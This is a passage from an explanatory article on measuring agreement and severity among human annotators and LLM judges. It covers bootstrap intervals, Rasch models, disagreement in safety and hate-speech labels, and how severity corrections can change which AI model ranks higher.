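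Those pairs may have agreed by chance. Seven analysts form 21 pairs. If two people rate ten cases at random, their weighted kappa is typically about 0.33 above or below zero, and the best of 21 such pairs should reach about 0.6. The high figures are therefore weak evidence that any two analysts shared a standard. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.03 doesn't prove that the analysts had no common standard either, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Agaram Sundar and Morabia also point to the small overlaps and uneven labels.

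The ten cases were more useful as material for discussion. One case had an average score of 4.33 and a pass from everyone who rated it, while another averaged 3.00 and split the analysts evenly between pass and fail. Discussing the second case could reveal a gap in the rubric, regardless of the kappa.

The paper also reports average ratings from 2.78 to 3.37 for the five reviewers of a separate collection, and attributes the differences to how severely each reviewer rated. Its records don't show which reviewers rated the same cases, so the reviewer with the lowest average may just have received the worst summaries.

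### Bootstrap intervals

Analysts often calculate an interval for kappa or alpha by bootstrapping, which needs no formula for the standard error. For Ana and Ben's 30 replies, it works like this:

1. Draw 30 replies at random from the 30, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each reply keeps both annotators' answers.
2. Calculate kappa for the new set.
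3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The rest span the 95 per cent interval.

The method uses the sample as a stand-in for all the replies that Ana and Ben might have rated, so it can't account for kinds of disagreement missing from the sample. If they agree on all ten replies, they also agree on every reply in each new set, and the interval goes from 1 to 1. But two people who agree only 75 per cent of the time have a 6 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten. Rare labels can also make kappa undefined. If only one of the ten replies has the fault and both annotators flag it, 35 per cent of the new sets will leave that reply out, and kappa for those sets is 0/0.

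Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested bootstrap intervals in simulations with 50, 100 and 200 items. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value in 95 per cent of simulations. The bootstrap intervals for Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha came close to that rate with 200 items but were further from it with fewer. The researchers didn't test sets smaller than 50.

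The usual formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that were too narrow in most of the simulations, even with 1,000 items, because its standard error is valid only when the true kappa is zero. For alpha, Krippendorff proposed a resampling method that draws from a table of paired ratings instead of drawing whole items. Zapf and colleagues found that, with 100 items, its intervals typically contained the true value only about 60 per cent of the time. An analyst using a ready-made program should check which resampling method it uses.

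Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, goes further and warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The paper is mainly about comparing the scores of AI systems, so it doesn't directly contradict the advice on agreement coefficients, but both sets of simulations give reason to distrust the bootstrap with few items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and it applies the same minimum to the human labels used to correct an automated judge.

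### Severity that varies from one kind of output to another

Suppose Ben is as strict as the expert on replies about cooking but scores replies about medicine 1.2 points lower. A calibration set with five of each gives him an average severity of 0.6. Adding 0.6 to his scores would leave them 0.6 too low on a batch that is all medical and make them 0.6 too high on one that is all cooking. The same problem can arise when a rater's severity differs between criteria, as it did with the second reviewer of job interviews.

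Finding such a pattern takes many more items than estimating the average. If the analyst splits n shared items into two equal halves, each half gives a severity estimate with a variance of σ²/(n/2), or 2σ²/n. The difference between two independent estimates has the sum of their variances:

**variance of the difference = 2σ²/n + 2σ²/n = 4σ²/n**

The analyst needs four times as many items to measure the difference as precisely as the overall severity, which has a variance of only σ²/n. With σ = 1 and ten items, the difference has a standard error of 0.63, and a real difference of 1 point would have about a 35 per cent chance of being statistically significant. With 40 items, the standard error falls to 0.32 and the chance rises to almost 90 per cent.

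Unequal groups need even more items. If a fraction f of the set belongs to one group, the variance of the difference is σ²/(n × f × (1 − f)). For a topic that makes up a tenth of the set, the analyst needs about 11 times as many items as for the overall average, rather than the four times needed with equal groups. Checking many topics also raises the chance of a false alarm. Even if Ben is equally severe on ten topics, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

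A judge's severity can also depend on which model wrote the output. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge to score legal answers from six AI systems from 1 to 5. Two annotators with legal training scored 120 of the answers, 20 from each system. The weighted kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.845, and the judge's average was only 0.1 points below theirs. But the judge scored one system 0.35 points above the annotators' average and another 0.75 points below it.

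The agreement figures imply that the differences between the judge's and the annotators' scores on individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1 point. With 20 answers per system, each system's average gap has a standard error of about 1/√20 = 0.22. The gap of 0.75 is probably real, although the largest of six gaps tends to be an overestimate. Most of the other gaps could be due to chance. The 120 answers are good evidence that the judge can generally tell good legal answers from bad ones, as these two annotators see them. They can't provide a reliable correction for each system, because each correction would have a margin of error of about ±0.4. A single correction of 0.1 for all systems would be more precise but would leave nearly all of the 0.75-point gap.

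*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* similarly warns that using one calibration set for several models can fail if a judge makes different errors on each model.

### Regression to the mean

Severity may also vary with the quality of the output, but here the data can show a strong pattern where none exists. Suppose the quality of a set of replies has a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.64, and the expert's noise has a variance of 0.36. Quality then accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the expert's scores. For normally distributed scores, the best guess at a reply's quality is therefore only 64 per cent of the way from the mean to the expert's score:

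**expected quality = 4 + 0.64 × (expert's score − 4)**

An annotator with no severity gives scores that match the true quality on average. The table compares this annotator with the expert.

| Expert's score | Annotator's average score | Apparent severity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.72 | −0.72 |

An annotator who treats all replies alike can look harsh on good replies and lenient on poor ones when compared with an expert. The replies that the expert scored 6 include more that the expert happened to overrate than underrate. The annotator's scores for those replies don't share the expert's errors, so they tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Collecting more items doesn't remove this false pattern and makes it look more convincing.

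Sorting the replies by the annotator's own scores reverses the pattern. If the annotator's noise has a variance of 0.64, quality accounts for only half of the variance in the annotator's scores. Replies the annotator scored 6 will then average 5 from the expert, and replies scored 2 will average 3, so the annotator looks 1 point too lenient on good replies and 1 point too harsh on poor ones. If the pattern reverses when the analyst sorts by the other rater's scores, noise is probably the main cause. It is safer to sort by a second expert's scores and leave those scores out of the severity calculation.

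Qian and colleagues chose their 120 answers partly by the judge's score, so regression to the mean probably influenced their results. The annotators averaged about 1.3 on answers the judge scored 1, and about 4.7 on answers it scored 5. The judge may be too harsh on bad answers and too generous with good ones, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. So would the limits of the scale, because annotators can't score below 1 or above 5.

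Neither explanation fits the nine answers that the judge scored 4. Both annotators gave all nine a 5, which is further than a 4 from the overall average of about 3. Qian and colleagues conclude that the annotators and the judge disagreed about what separates a 4 from a 5. That seems right, but nine answers are too few to show how common the disagreement is. The 95 per cent interval for the share of 4s that the annotators would raise is about 70 to 100 per cent. The disagreement didn't affect the study's accuracy figures, which counted both 4s and 5s as correct.

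### Unusual items and mistaken experts

A severity estimate applies to replies like those in the calibration set. If the developer fills the set with memorable replies, such as obvious failures and perfect answers, Ben may match the expert on all of them and still be strict on the middling replies that make up most of his work. The developer can avoid this by choosing the shared replies at random from those Ben will rate, at least until a new model writes different kinds of reply. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a mismatch between the calibration items and later replies can bias a correction without showing up in the paper's own diagnostic checks. The only remedy is to have the expert score some of the later replies too.

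The expert can also be wrong. If the expert types a 4 instead of a 7 for one of ten replies, every annotator's estimated severity falls by 0.3. This kind of slip is fairly easy to find because all the annotators will have scored that reply much higher than the expert did.

A calibration set scored by one expert can't show whether that expert is consistently too harsh. If the expert scores every reply half a point too low, all the annotators look half a point more lenient than they are, and the correction lowers their scores to match the expert's. Having the same expert score more replies doesn't help, because the expert is equally harsh on those. A second expert could reveal the problem, but only if the two formed their standards separately. The two annotators in the *GANDR* study agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.979, but both were collaborators on the project, and the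 paper acknowledges that they may have shared the same expectations.

### Severity that changes over time

An accurate estimate can also go out of date. If Ben becomes 0.1 points more lenient each month, his correction will be 0.6 points off after six months, as much as the margin of error from ten shared items.

Ten more ratings will reveal only a large change in Ben's severity. If he rates the same ten replies again, the expert's noise cancels, as it does when comparing two annotators, and the estimated change has a standard error of 0.36. His severity would have to change by about 0.7 points before the analyst could be confident that it had changed. He may also remember his earlier scores, which would hide a change. With ten new replies, the standard error is 0.45, and his severity would have to change by about 0.9 points.

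An automated judge can change abruptly when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli made five comparisons between versions of language models that graded essays, and in all five, severity shifted by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One provider also restricted access to an older model during the study, which Sunkavalli discovered through routine checks on the models' identity. A correction estimated for one version should therefore not be carried over to the next.

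Statisticians have extended the Rasch model to follow such changes. Some earlier versions let each annotator's severity shift over time. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, instead concentrate on the order in which an annotator rates things. In simplified form, their model splits an annotator's severity into three parts:

**severity = strictness on this criterion + strictness towards this output + effect of the previous output**

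The last part allows for contrast, since a mediocre reply may look worse straight after an excellent one. Some annotators may be more prone to this than others. The model also lets an annotator's ability to tell good outputs from poor ones change gradually as they learn or get tired.

If a calibration set contains only ten replies, each rated once by Ben on a single criterion, we can't tell whether he was especially strict towards one reply or its score reflects ordinary noise. Separating the two is possible in the clinical example that Mignemi and colleagues analyse, even with only 30 subjects, because the raters judged each subject on many criteria.

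With few shared replies, the developer can gain more from arranging them well. Giving each annotator the replies in a different random order stops the same reply from always following an excellent one. Spreading them through the project, instead of putting them all at the start, makes the severity estimate an average over the whole period. That estimate is suitable for correcting a model's overall average if the model's replies are spread over the same period, but the shared replies still give only a rough measure of how severity changes over time. If Ben's severity changes steadily and he rates 40 shared replies at even intervals, the estimate of his total change has a standard error of √(12/40), or 0.55 points.

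## When should an annotator's difference be kept?

A severity correction assumes that each output has a single level of quality, that all annotators perceive it, and that they differ only in how they turn it into a score. If Ana and Ben find a reply equally helpful but Ana gives it a 7 and Ben a 5, adding two points to Ben's score loses no information. But if they are rating whether a reply is harmful or offensive, Ben may disagree with Ana about what counts as harm, and the correction would hide that disagreement.

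### Error or information?

Many researchers who study offensive language want to preserve disagreement between annotators, a position called perspectivism. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) argues that recognising hate speech requires judging intent, context and social norms, so a comment may have no single correct label. A majority vote can then discard the views of the people the comment targets.

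*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) points out that a model trained on all the labels also learns from mistakes and random clicking. But methods that estimate each annotator's accuracy, such as Dawid and Skene's, can wrongly give low estimates to competent annotators who consistently hold a minority view.

Models with one common scale, such as the Rasch model, have a similar weakness. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that such models treat differences in perception as misfit. Removing annotators whose answers fit badly, as the Measuring Hate Speech corpus team did, can therefore remove unusual views of what is hateful from the data.

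Clearer criteria don't always avoid the problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether a teacher may quote such language. Anyone who clarifies this ambiguous wording has to decide whether keeping out offensive language matters more than letting the teacher quote it.

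### An annotator who marks half the replies unsafe

Suppose several annotators each judge the same 100 replies. On average they mark 20 as unsafe, but Dan marks 50. The developer can group the replies by how many of the other annotators marked them unsafe and see which groups contain Dan's extra marks.

| Others who mark the reply unsafe | Replies | Flags from an average annotator | Dan's flags if he has a lower threshold | Dan's flags if he has another idea of harm |
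|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The lower-threshold column adds about 2.25 to the log-odds that Dan rates each reply unsafe, as a Rasch model would. He then flags nearly everything the others flag, plus many borderline replies. In the last column, he passes half of the replies that most people consider unsafe and flags more than half of those that almost nobody considers unsafe, which a different threshold on the same scale can't explain.

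Dan could still be clicking at random, since that would give about 5, 10, 15 and 20 flags. To find out, the developer can check whether the replies he flagged have something in common and ask him to judge some of them again. If he flags the same replies both times, and most of them change the subject when a user says something hateful, he is probably applying a rule.

Oesterling and colleagues automated this search for rules. They listed features of 350 chatbot conversations, such as "the model asks a follow-up question", and found combinations that predicted which conversations each annotator would label unsafe. They compared these rules with rules that predicted experts' labels. Some annotators had flagged conversations in which only the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting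 the user, or when it asked questions that kept a harmful topic going.

An annotator who judges the user's message has misunderstood the task and should redo those items with clearer instructions. An objection to a change of subject is a defensible view that the policy didn't address. Subtracting a constant is the wrong remedy in both cases. However, the rules only approximate what annotators were thinking, and Oesterling and colleagues tested the rules' accuracy mainly on language models playing annotators.

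Sometimes the scores don't show why an annotator differs. If every borderline reply in the set also changes the subject, an annotator with a low threshold would flag the same replies as one who objects to changing the subject. The developer can tell the two apart by adding harmless replies that change the subject and borderline replies that don't.

If Dan's scores are higher by the same amount everywhere, extra replies won't show whether he thinks all the replies are more dangerous than other people do or just prefers high numbers. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models harm disabled people, has scores like this. Four annotators' median ratings of how harmful the prompts were ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the categories of harm had a correlation of 0.99. A constant correction would fit those category averages well, whatever the reason for the gap. It would help less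 with judgements of the models' responses as "harmful" or "safe", where agreement was low (kappa averaged 0.31).

### A Rasch analysis of the DICES safety ratings

The 350 conversations come from DICES, a public collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. 123 people in the United States each rated all 350. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), they answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. Analysts usually call a conversation unsafe if any answer is "unsafe", so a person who interprets one question broadly can look strict overall.

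Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the ratings that five randomly chosen people gave to 100 of the conversations. The model covered an overall rating and five narrower ones, each answered no, unsure or yes.

The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. As in the hate speech data, higher severity means that a rater found less harm. The least severe rater's odds of choosing a harm rating over the next lower one were therefore about 12 times (e^2.49) the most severe rater's.

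Each rater's answers fitted the model acceptably, with mean squares between 0.89 and 1.16. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters applied different standards consistently, and that the differences reflect legitimate views of harm rather than errors that need correcting.

The analysis gives better evidence that raters' differences are consistent than that they are legitimate. The most severe rater's scores were nearly always close to zero, which could reflect a considered view or answering "no" without reading. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the creators of DICES judged 19 of the 123 raters unreliable. If Niu and colleagues drew from all 123, as their description suggests, they had a 57 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 19.

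Severity doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. The intraclass correlation was 0.62 for political affiliation but only 0.03 for breaches of policy, so the raters barely agreed on which conversations broke policy. The leftover variation also suggested that the six ratings measured several different qualities, whereas the model assumes they measure one. (The overall rating partly repeats the other five, which complicates that test.) This evidence doesn't show whether the raters' differences are errors. We would learn more from the raters' reasons, or from a second set of answers from the same people, than from a larger Rasch analysis.

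### Grouping annotators by viewpoint

Cucco and colleagues tried to separate strictness from viewpoint directly. Ten people labelled the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The number they called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39. The researchers modelled each answer as:

**probability of answering "racist" = Φ(λθ − γ)**

Here θ is the comment's position on a scale of racism, λ is how closely the annotator's answers follow that scale, and γ is the annotator's threshold. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the result into a probability. The model also sorts annotators into clusters, each with its own scale, and estimates the number of clusters from the data.

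It found two clusters, with six annotators in one and four in the other. A severity correction suits annotators 1 and 9, who were in the same cluster but had thresholds of 2.03 and −0.09. Annotator 1 had an even chance of calling a comment racist when it was about 1.4 standard deviations above average (2.03/1.47), while annotator 9 reached that point at roughly the average comment.

It doesn't suit annotators 9 and 10. Their thresholds were almost equal (−0.09 and −0.12), but they were in different clusters, and the two clusters' scales correlated at only 0.60. Both were quick to call a comment racist, but they differed more about which comments deserved the label. The clusters disagreed most about political comments, where it was unclear whether the writer was expressing an opinion or hostility.

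The model assigns each annotator entirely to one cluster, so it can't represent someone who holds a mix of the two views. It also treats every answer as a genuine judgement. Because there were only ten annotators, the result is better evidence that one scale was not enough than that there are exactly two ways of seeing racism.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also groups annotators by how much they agree instead of by background. Differences in strictness can also lower agreement, so an analyst using this approach should check that the clusters don't simply separate strict annotators from lenient ones.

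### How much disagreement do demographic groups explain?

The ten annotators in Cucco and colleagues' study had similar backgrounds, so grouping them by age or education would probably have missed the clusters. Larger studies also find that demographic groups explain little of the disagreement between annotators. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections, including DICES. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in people's labels for the same item, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7 per cent. Agreement within groups differed from agreement across groups by at most 3.1 percentage points. Knowing Dan's age or ethnicity would therefore do very little to explain why he marks so many replies unsafe.

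Small group differences can still matter in averages, as Wang and colleagues point out, because averaging reduces only the individual variation.

Groups may also differ only on certain content, and a single severity per annotator or group cannot represent such a difference. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, gave each annotator a separate baseline and then looked for further effects. In a collection of Reddit comments, no personal characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but hateful words raised older annotators' offensiveness scores more than younger ones'. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers screened a very large number of possible effects and the patterns varied between collections. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) also found that the effect of DICES raters' backgrounds depended partly on how harmful a conversation was.

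Annotators who share a threshold can also appear to share a viewpoint. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis of DICES, agreement was 0.218 among white men and 0.173 between white men and everyone else. The researchers attribute the white men's agreement to a strong tendency to answer "safe", by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for all raters. They acknowledge that their method can't separate disagreements worth keeping from those caused by poor training.

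In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measure polarization, a split into opposing camps, by looking for a second peak in the scores. If 5, 1, 0, 1 and 3 people choose levels 1 to 5 respectively, the counts fall from the main peak and then rise again. Polarization is the largest rise between neighbouring levels, here 2, divided by the height of the main peak, here 5, which gives 0.4. Counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 never rise again, so their polarization is 0.

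Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos test whether a group helps explain the split by comparing polarization inside the group with polarization inside random groups of the same size. For ratings of bias in the 350 DICES conversations, the effects were statistically significant for Black and Asian raters, but both were smaller than 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reasonably reliable estimates required up to about 20 annotators per item, more than most projects can afford.

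They also report that in collections with about five annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarized in every possible group of three or more annotators, while every DICES conversation had at least one group without polarization. The DICES result was inevitable because, with about 70 or more annotators and three possible answers, at least three people must have given the same one. The contrast therefore reflects the number of annotators and doesn't show that the DICES annotators' views were easier to explain.

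### Alternatives to one corrected score

A developer who wants to keep differences of opinion can report the distribution of answers, because a single label for each item would hide the disagreement. In Cucco and colleagues' data, the ten annotators unanimously judged 23.8 per cent of comments not racist and 5.2 per cent racist, and disagreed about the other 71 per cent.

A distribution of ratings reflects carelessness and misunderstood instructions as well as real opinions, and it depends on whom the developer hired. It is also imprecise with few annotators. If two out of five mark a reply unsafe, the 95 per cent interval for the share of similar people who would do so is about 12 to 77 per cent. The developer still has to decide whether to block the reply.

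Reporting results by group can reveal that a model offends some people much more than others. But members of a group often disagree with each other, and the groups are often too small. If 30 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another consider a reply unsafe, the developer would need about 180 people from each group for that gap to reach two standard errors. Groups can also differ in several ways at once. Among the 104 DICES raters whom Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, 18 of the 25 white raters were in the oldest age group, but only 5 of the 23 Black raters were, so a comparison by race is partly a comparison by age. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against using group results to infer what an individual thinks.

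Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, gives each group its own correct label for every item while estimating how careless each annotator is. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method that assumes one correct label for everyone. But the simulated members of a group always agreed unless they were careless, while real people in the same group can disagree even when they are careful. The method was also less accurate for the minority group, which made up a fifth of the annotators. With five labels per item, about a third of items would have no label from that group.

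The developer can instead state whose standard the criteria express. The question "Is this harmful?" doesn't specify who might be harmed. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, 79 per cent of annotators gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. A criterion that specifies which of these harms to rate removes a source of disagreement unrelated to how strict annotators are.

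The choice of standard also affects which annotators look unreliable. Mishra and colleagues measured how consistently different demographic groups gave higher harm scores to more harmful images. When experts following written guidelines decided which images were harmful, the scores of Latino and East Asian groups tracked harm least well. When the other members of the public decided, the scores of the Black groups did. Mishra and colleagues advise against excluding anyone based on these statistics, which don't show why the groups differed.

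Naming a standard discloses the developer's choice but doesn't justify it. In *DisaBench*, a fifth person settled 143 disagreements between pairs of annotators, calling 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe. These decisions made up 27 per cent of all the labels, and a different person might have produced a different rate of harm.

The stated standard determines what to do with the 22 replies that Dan flagged and almost nobody else did. If changing the subject is safe under the criteria, those flags are mistakes by that standard, and he should judge the replies again after reading the rule. If the criteria are meant to capture what users themselves find harmful, the flags are part of the answer and the developer should keep them. Shrinking his estimated severity wouldn't resolve this, because the calculation doesn't account for why he differs.

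## Does correction change which model looks better?

Adding two points to all of Ben's scores raises the average of every model he rated. It can change which of two models has the higher average only if he gave a larger share of one model's ratings than of the other's.

### When severity cancels

Let s be an annotator's severity, and let a and b be the shares of model A's and model B's ratings that this annotator gave. Under the additive model, with the sums running over all annotators:

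**average for A = overall mean + quality of A − Σ(a × s) + noise**

**average for B = overall mean + quality of B − Σ(b × s) + noise**

Subtracting one from the other gives:

**A − B = quality of A − quality of B − Σ((a − b) × s) + noise**

If each annotator's share of the ratings is the same for both models, every a − b is zero and severity doesn't affect the comparison. Annotators can still do different amounts of work, so Ben could give 90 per cent of each model's ratings.

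In the earlier example of two equally good models, a strict annotator (severity 0.6) gave 80 per cent of model A's ratings and 20 per cent of model B's, and a lenient one (severity −0.6) gave the rest. Multiplying each annotator's severity by their share of A's ratings minus their share of B's, then adding the results, gives 0.6 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.72, which is the false gap between the models.

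When the shares are equal, correcting for severity moves both averages by the same amount, so it can't change which model scores higher, even if the severity estimates are poor.

However, a rater's severity cancels out only if it is the same for both models. If Ben takes 0.5 points off model A's replies and 0.1 off model B's, he favours model B by 0.4 points, even if the developer divides the work evenly.

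### Separate groups of annotators

Now suppose J annotators rate model A and J different people rate model B, all drawn at random and doing equal amounts of work. The average severity of each group has a variance of τ²/J, where τ is the standard deviation of severity between annotators. The variances of the two independent groups add up:

**extra variance in A − B = 2τ²/J**

With τ = 0.5 and five annotators per model, the extra variance is 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.1, so differences in annotator severity alone typically shift the difference between the models' average ratings by about 0.32 points. If each model gets 300 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, an ordinary significance test uses a standard error of only √(2/300) = 0.08. The test would therefore give a significant difference between two equally good models about 62 per cent of the time.

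Collecting more ratings from the same people raises the rate of false findings. With 3,000 ratings per model, the assumed standard error shrinks to 0.03 but the error from severity stays the same, so the rate rises to about 87 per cent.

### Rankings, absolute scores and pass marks

Even a severity that cancels in a ranking can affect other uses of the scores.

| Use of the scores | Annotators give equal shares of both models' ratings | Different annotators rate each model |
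|---|---|---|
| Rank models by average score | Constant severity cancels | Severity can change the order |
| Report one model's average | The panel's average severity remains | Each group's average severity remains |
| Apply a pass mark | Severity can change who passes | Severity can change who passes |

*A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* distinguishes relative error, which affects a ranking, from absolute error, which affects a comparison with a fixed standard. If the same J annotators rate every model equally often, then:

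**absolute error variance = relative error variance + τ²/J**

The last term is the same for every model, so it does not affect the ranking. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* explains the same point for test items.

With six annotators and τ = 0.5, the panel's average severity has a standard deviation of √(0.25/6) = 0.20. A model with a true average of 5.2 would have about a 16 per cent chance of missing a pass mark of 5, even with enough replies to make noise negligible. Correcting each annotator towards the panel's average wouldn't remove the panel's own severity, so the developer needs an outside reference rating or a different rule. One such rule is "at least as good as the current model", which turns the pass mark into a ranking if the same people rate both models.

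Severity can reverse a ranking even in a balanced project if the developer compares models by how many replies pass. Suppose scores for models A and B are normally distributed with an average of 5.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. If the pass mark is 5, an annotator of average severity passes 84 per cent of A's replies and 63 per cent of B's. An annotator who is one point stricter passes 16 per cent of A's and 37 per cent of B's. Most of A's replies score just above the pass mark, so the stricter annotator fails them, while more of B's score far enough above it to still pass. A developer who reports pass rates should therefore report average scores too.

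### Balanced assignment in translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used real ratings to test how much assignment matters. Professional translators marked major and minor errors in 15 sets of English–German translations and 13 sets of English–Chinese ones, mostly from machine translation systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by picking different subsets of the ratings. They called two studies consistent if every significant difference in one had the same direction in the other.

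When translators were assigned without restrictions, a lenient one could end up rating most of one system's output. Giving each translator an equal number of outputs from every system made rankings much more stable. Having one translator rate every system's version of the same document generally made them more stable still, and for English–German it roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. Equal numbers cancel out a translator's general strictness, and using the same document also cancels out any strictness about its subject or style.

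Converting each translator's scores to z-scores gave a large improvement when assignment was unrestricted, but usually a modest one when it was balanced. For English–Chinese, z-scores alone could make up for the lack of balance. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) has since adopted the balanced design to reduce annotator bias.

Stability is not the same as accuracy, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. A study that always produces the same wrong ranking is perfectly stable.

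### OpenAI's summaries after correction

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a case in which correction changed the ranking. They used the OpenAI news summaries mentioned earlier. The 15 annotators gave 6,312 ratings, scoring the summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Of the 19 sources of summaries, 17 were language models with different training or settings. The other two were the first three sentences of each article and summaries written by people.

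The paper gives 639 as the number of summaries in one place and as the number of articles in another. It is probably the number of summaries, because the paper reports that most annotators scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on, so 639 articles would have needed about 12,000 ratings.

For the 371 summaries scored by at least two people, weighted kappa was 0.48 for coverage and 0.47 for overall quality. Both values were close to that for accuracy and well above that for coherence. Three annotators were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Annotator 10, one of the severe ones, also tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

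Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the sources by raw averages, by a Rasch-type model that ignores annotators, and by a many-facet Rasch model that gives each annotator a severity and a separate set of thresholds. By raw average, the best language model was Google's T5, followed by an OpenAI model trained on news summaries. A model that OpenAI had trained on Reddit posts and then improved with human feedback was third. It moved up to second under the Rasch-type model. Under the many-facet model, it and a smaller human-feedback model overtook all the other language models and the summaries written by people.

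The table shows these four models with the raw scores for overall quality from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

| Model | Parameters | Average overall score (1–7) | Place among language models after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on news summaries | 11 billion | 5.92 | Third |
| OpenAI model trained on news summaries | 6.7 billion | 5.40 | Fourth |
| OpenAI model trained with human feedback | 6.7 billion | 5.25 | First or second |
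| OpenAI model trained with human feedback | 1.3 billion | 4.86 | First or second |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources had looked good only because lenient annotators scored them, and that others had looked bad because their annotators were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale. They note that the annotators who rated the larger human-feedback model were harsh, especially annotator 10.

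Constant severity is unlikely to explain such a large change. The smaller human-feedback model was 1.06 points behind T5 before correction, so its annotators would have had to be about a point harsher on average than T5's. But most annotators scored all 19 summaries of an article, so annotator 10 would have lowered T5's average by about as much as the other models' averages. Annotators who avoid the ends of the scale would normally shrink T5's lead without reversing it.

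Length may explain more of the raw gap than severity does. The larger human-feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters and T5's averaged 316. OpenAI found that the two models scored almost equally at similar lengths.

### Can separate Rasch estimates be ranked?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately to each of the 19 sources, which makes the new ranking hard to interpret. A Rasch model uses only the differences between quality, difficulty and severity, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. If the analyst sets the average quality of the summaries to zero in each fit, all 19 sources come out equal. The usual alternative is to set the average severity of the annotators to zero, but this fails to remove the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

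For example, suppose two annotators who are both one point too strict rate an AI model whose true average is 5, and give it an average of 4. Two other annotators, who are neither strict nor lenient, rate a second AI model whose true average is 4.5, and give it 4.5. An analyst who fits each AI model's ratings separately, with average severity set to zero, will conclude that all four annotators are normal and the second AI model is better. This example uses points instead of logits, but the same thing happens in a Rasch model. Separate fits can show that one annotator is stricter than another who rated the same AI model, but not that one AI model had stricter annotators than the other.

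Sachdeva and Boudol dealt with a similar problem when they compared a scale based on human ratings with one based on language models' ratings. They shifted one scale by a constant so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both, and then compared the difficulties of the other questions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no such link between their 19 scales. Linking them through a criterion such as accuracy would require that criterion to be equally difficult for every source, which is doubtful when one source copies the first three sentences of the article.

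The model estimates separate thresholds for each annotator, so a 7 from someone who rarely gives one counts as evidence of very high quality. With few ratings per annotator and source, the thresholds are imprecise, and a few scores can change a source's estimate substantially. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that some of their estimates of annotators' behaviour rest on small samples.

They also tried one model for all the data, with a separate term for each source, but couldn't estimate it. One likely reason is that each summary comes from only one source, so adding a point to a source's quality and subtracting a point from the quality of each of its summaries leaves all the predictions unchanged. An analyst could avoid this by leaving out the source term. They could estimate one severity for each annotator across all the summaries, then average the estimated quality of each source's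 summaries.

As a simpler check without a Rasch model, the analyst can take every annotator who scored both T5's and the human-feedback model's summary of the same article and subtract one score from the other, which cancels the annotator's severity. If T5 still has the higher average, correcting for constant severity can't justify ranking it third.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept. The results are good evidence that the choice of statistical model can change a ranking, but weak evidence that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

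### How many ratings does each item need?

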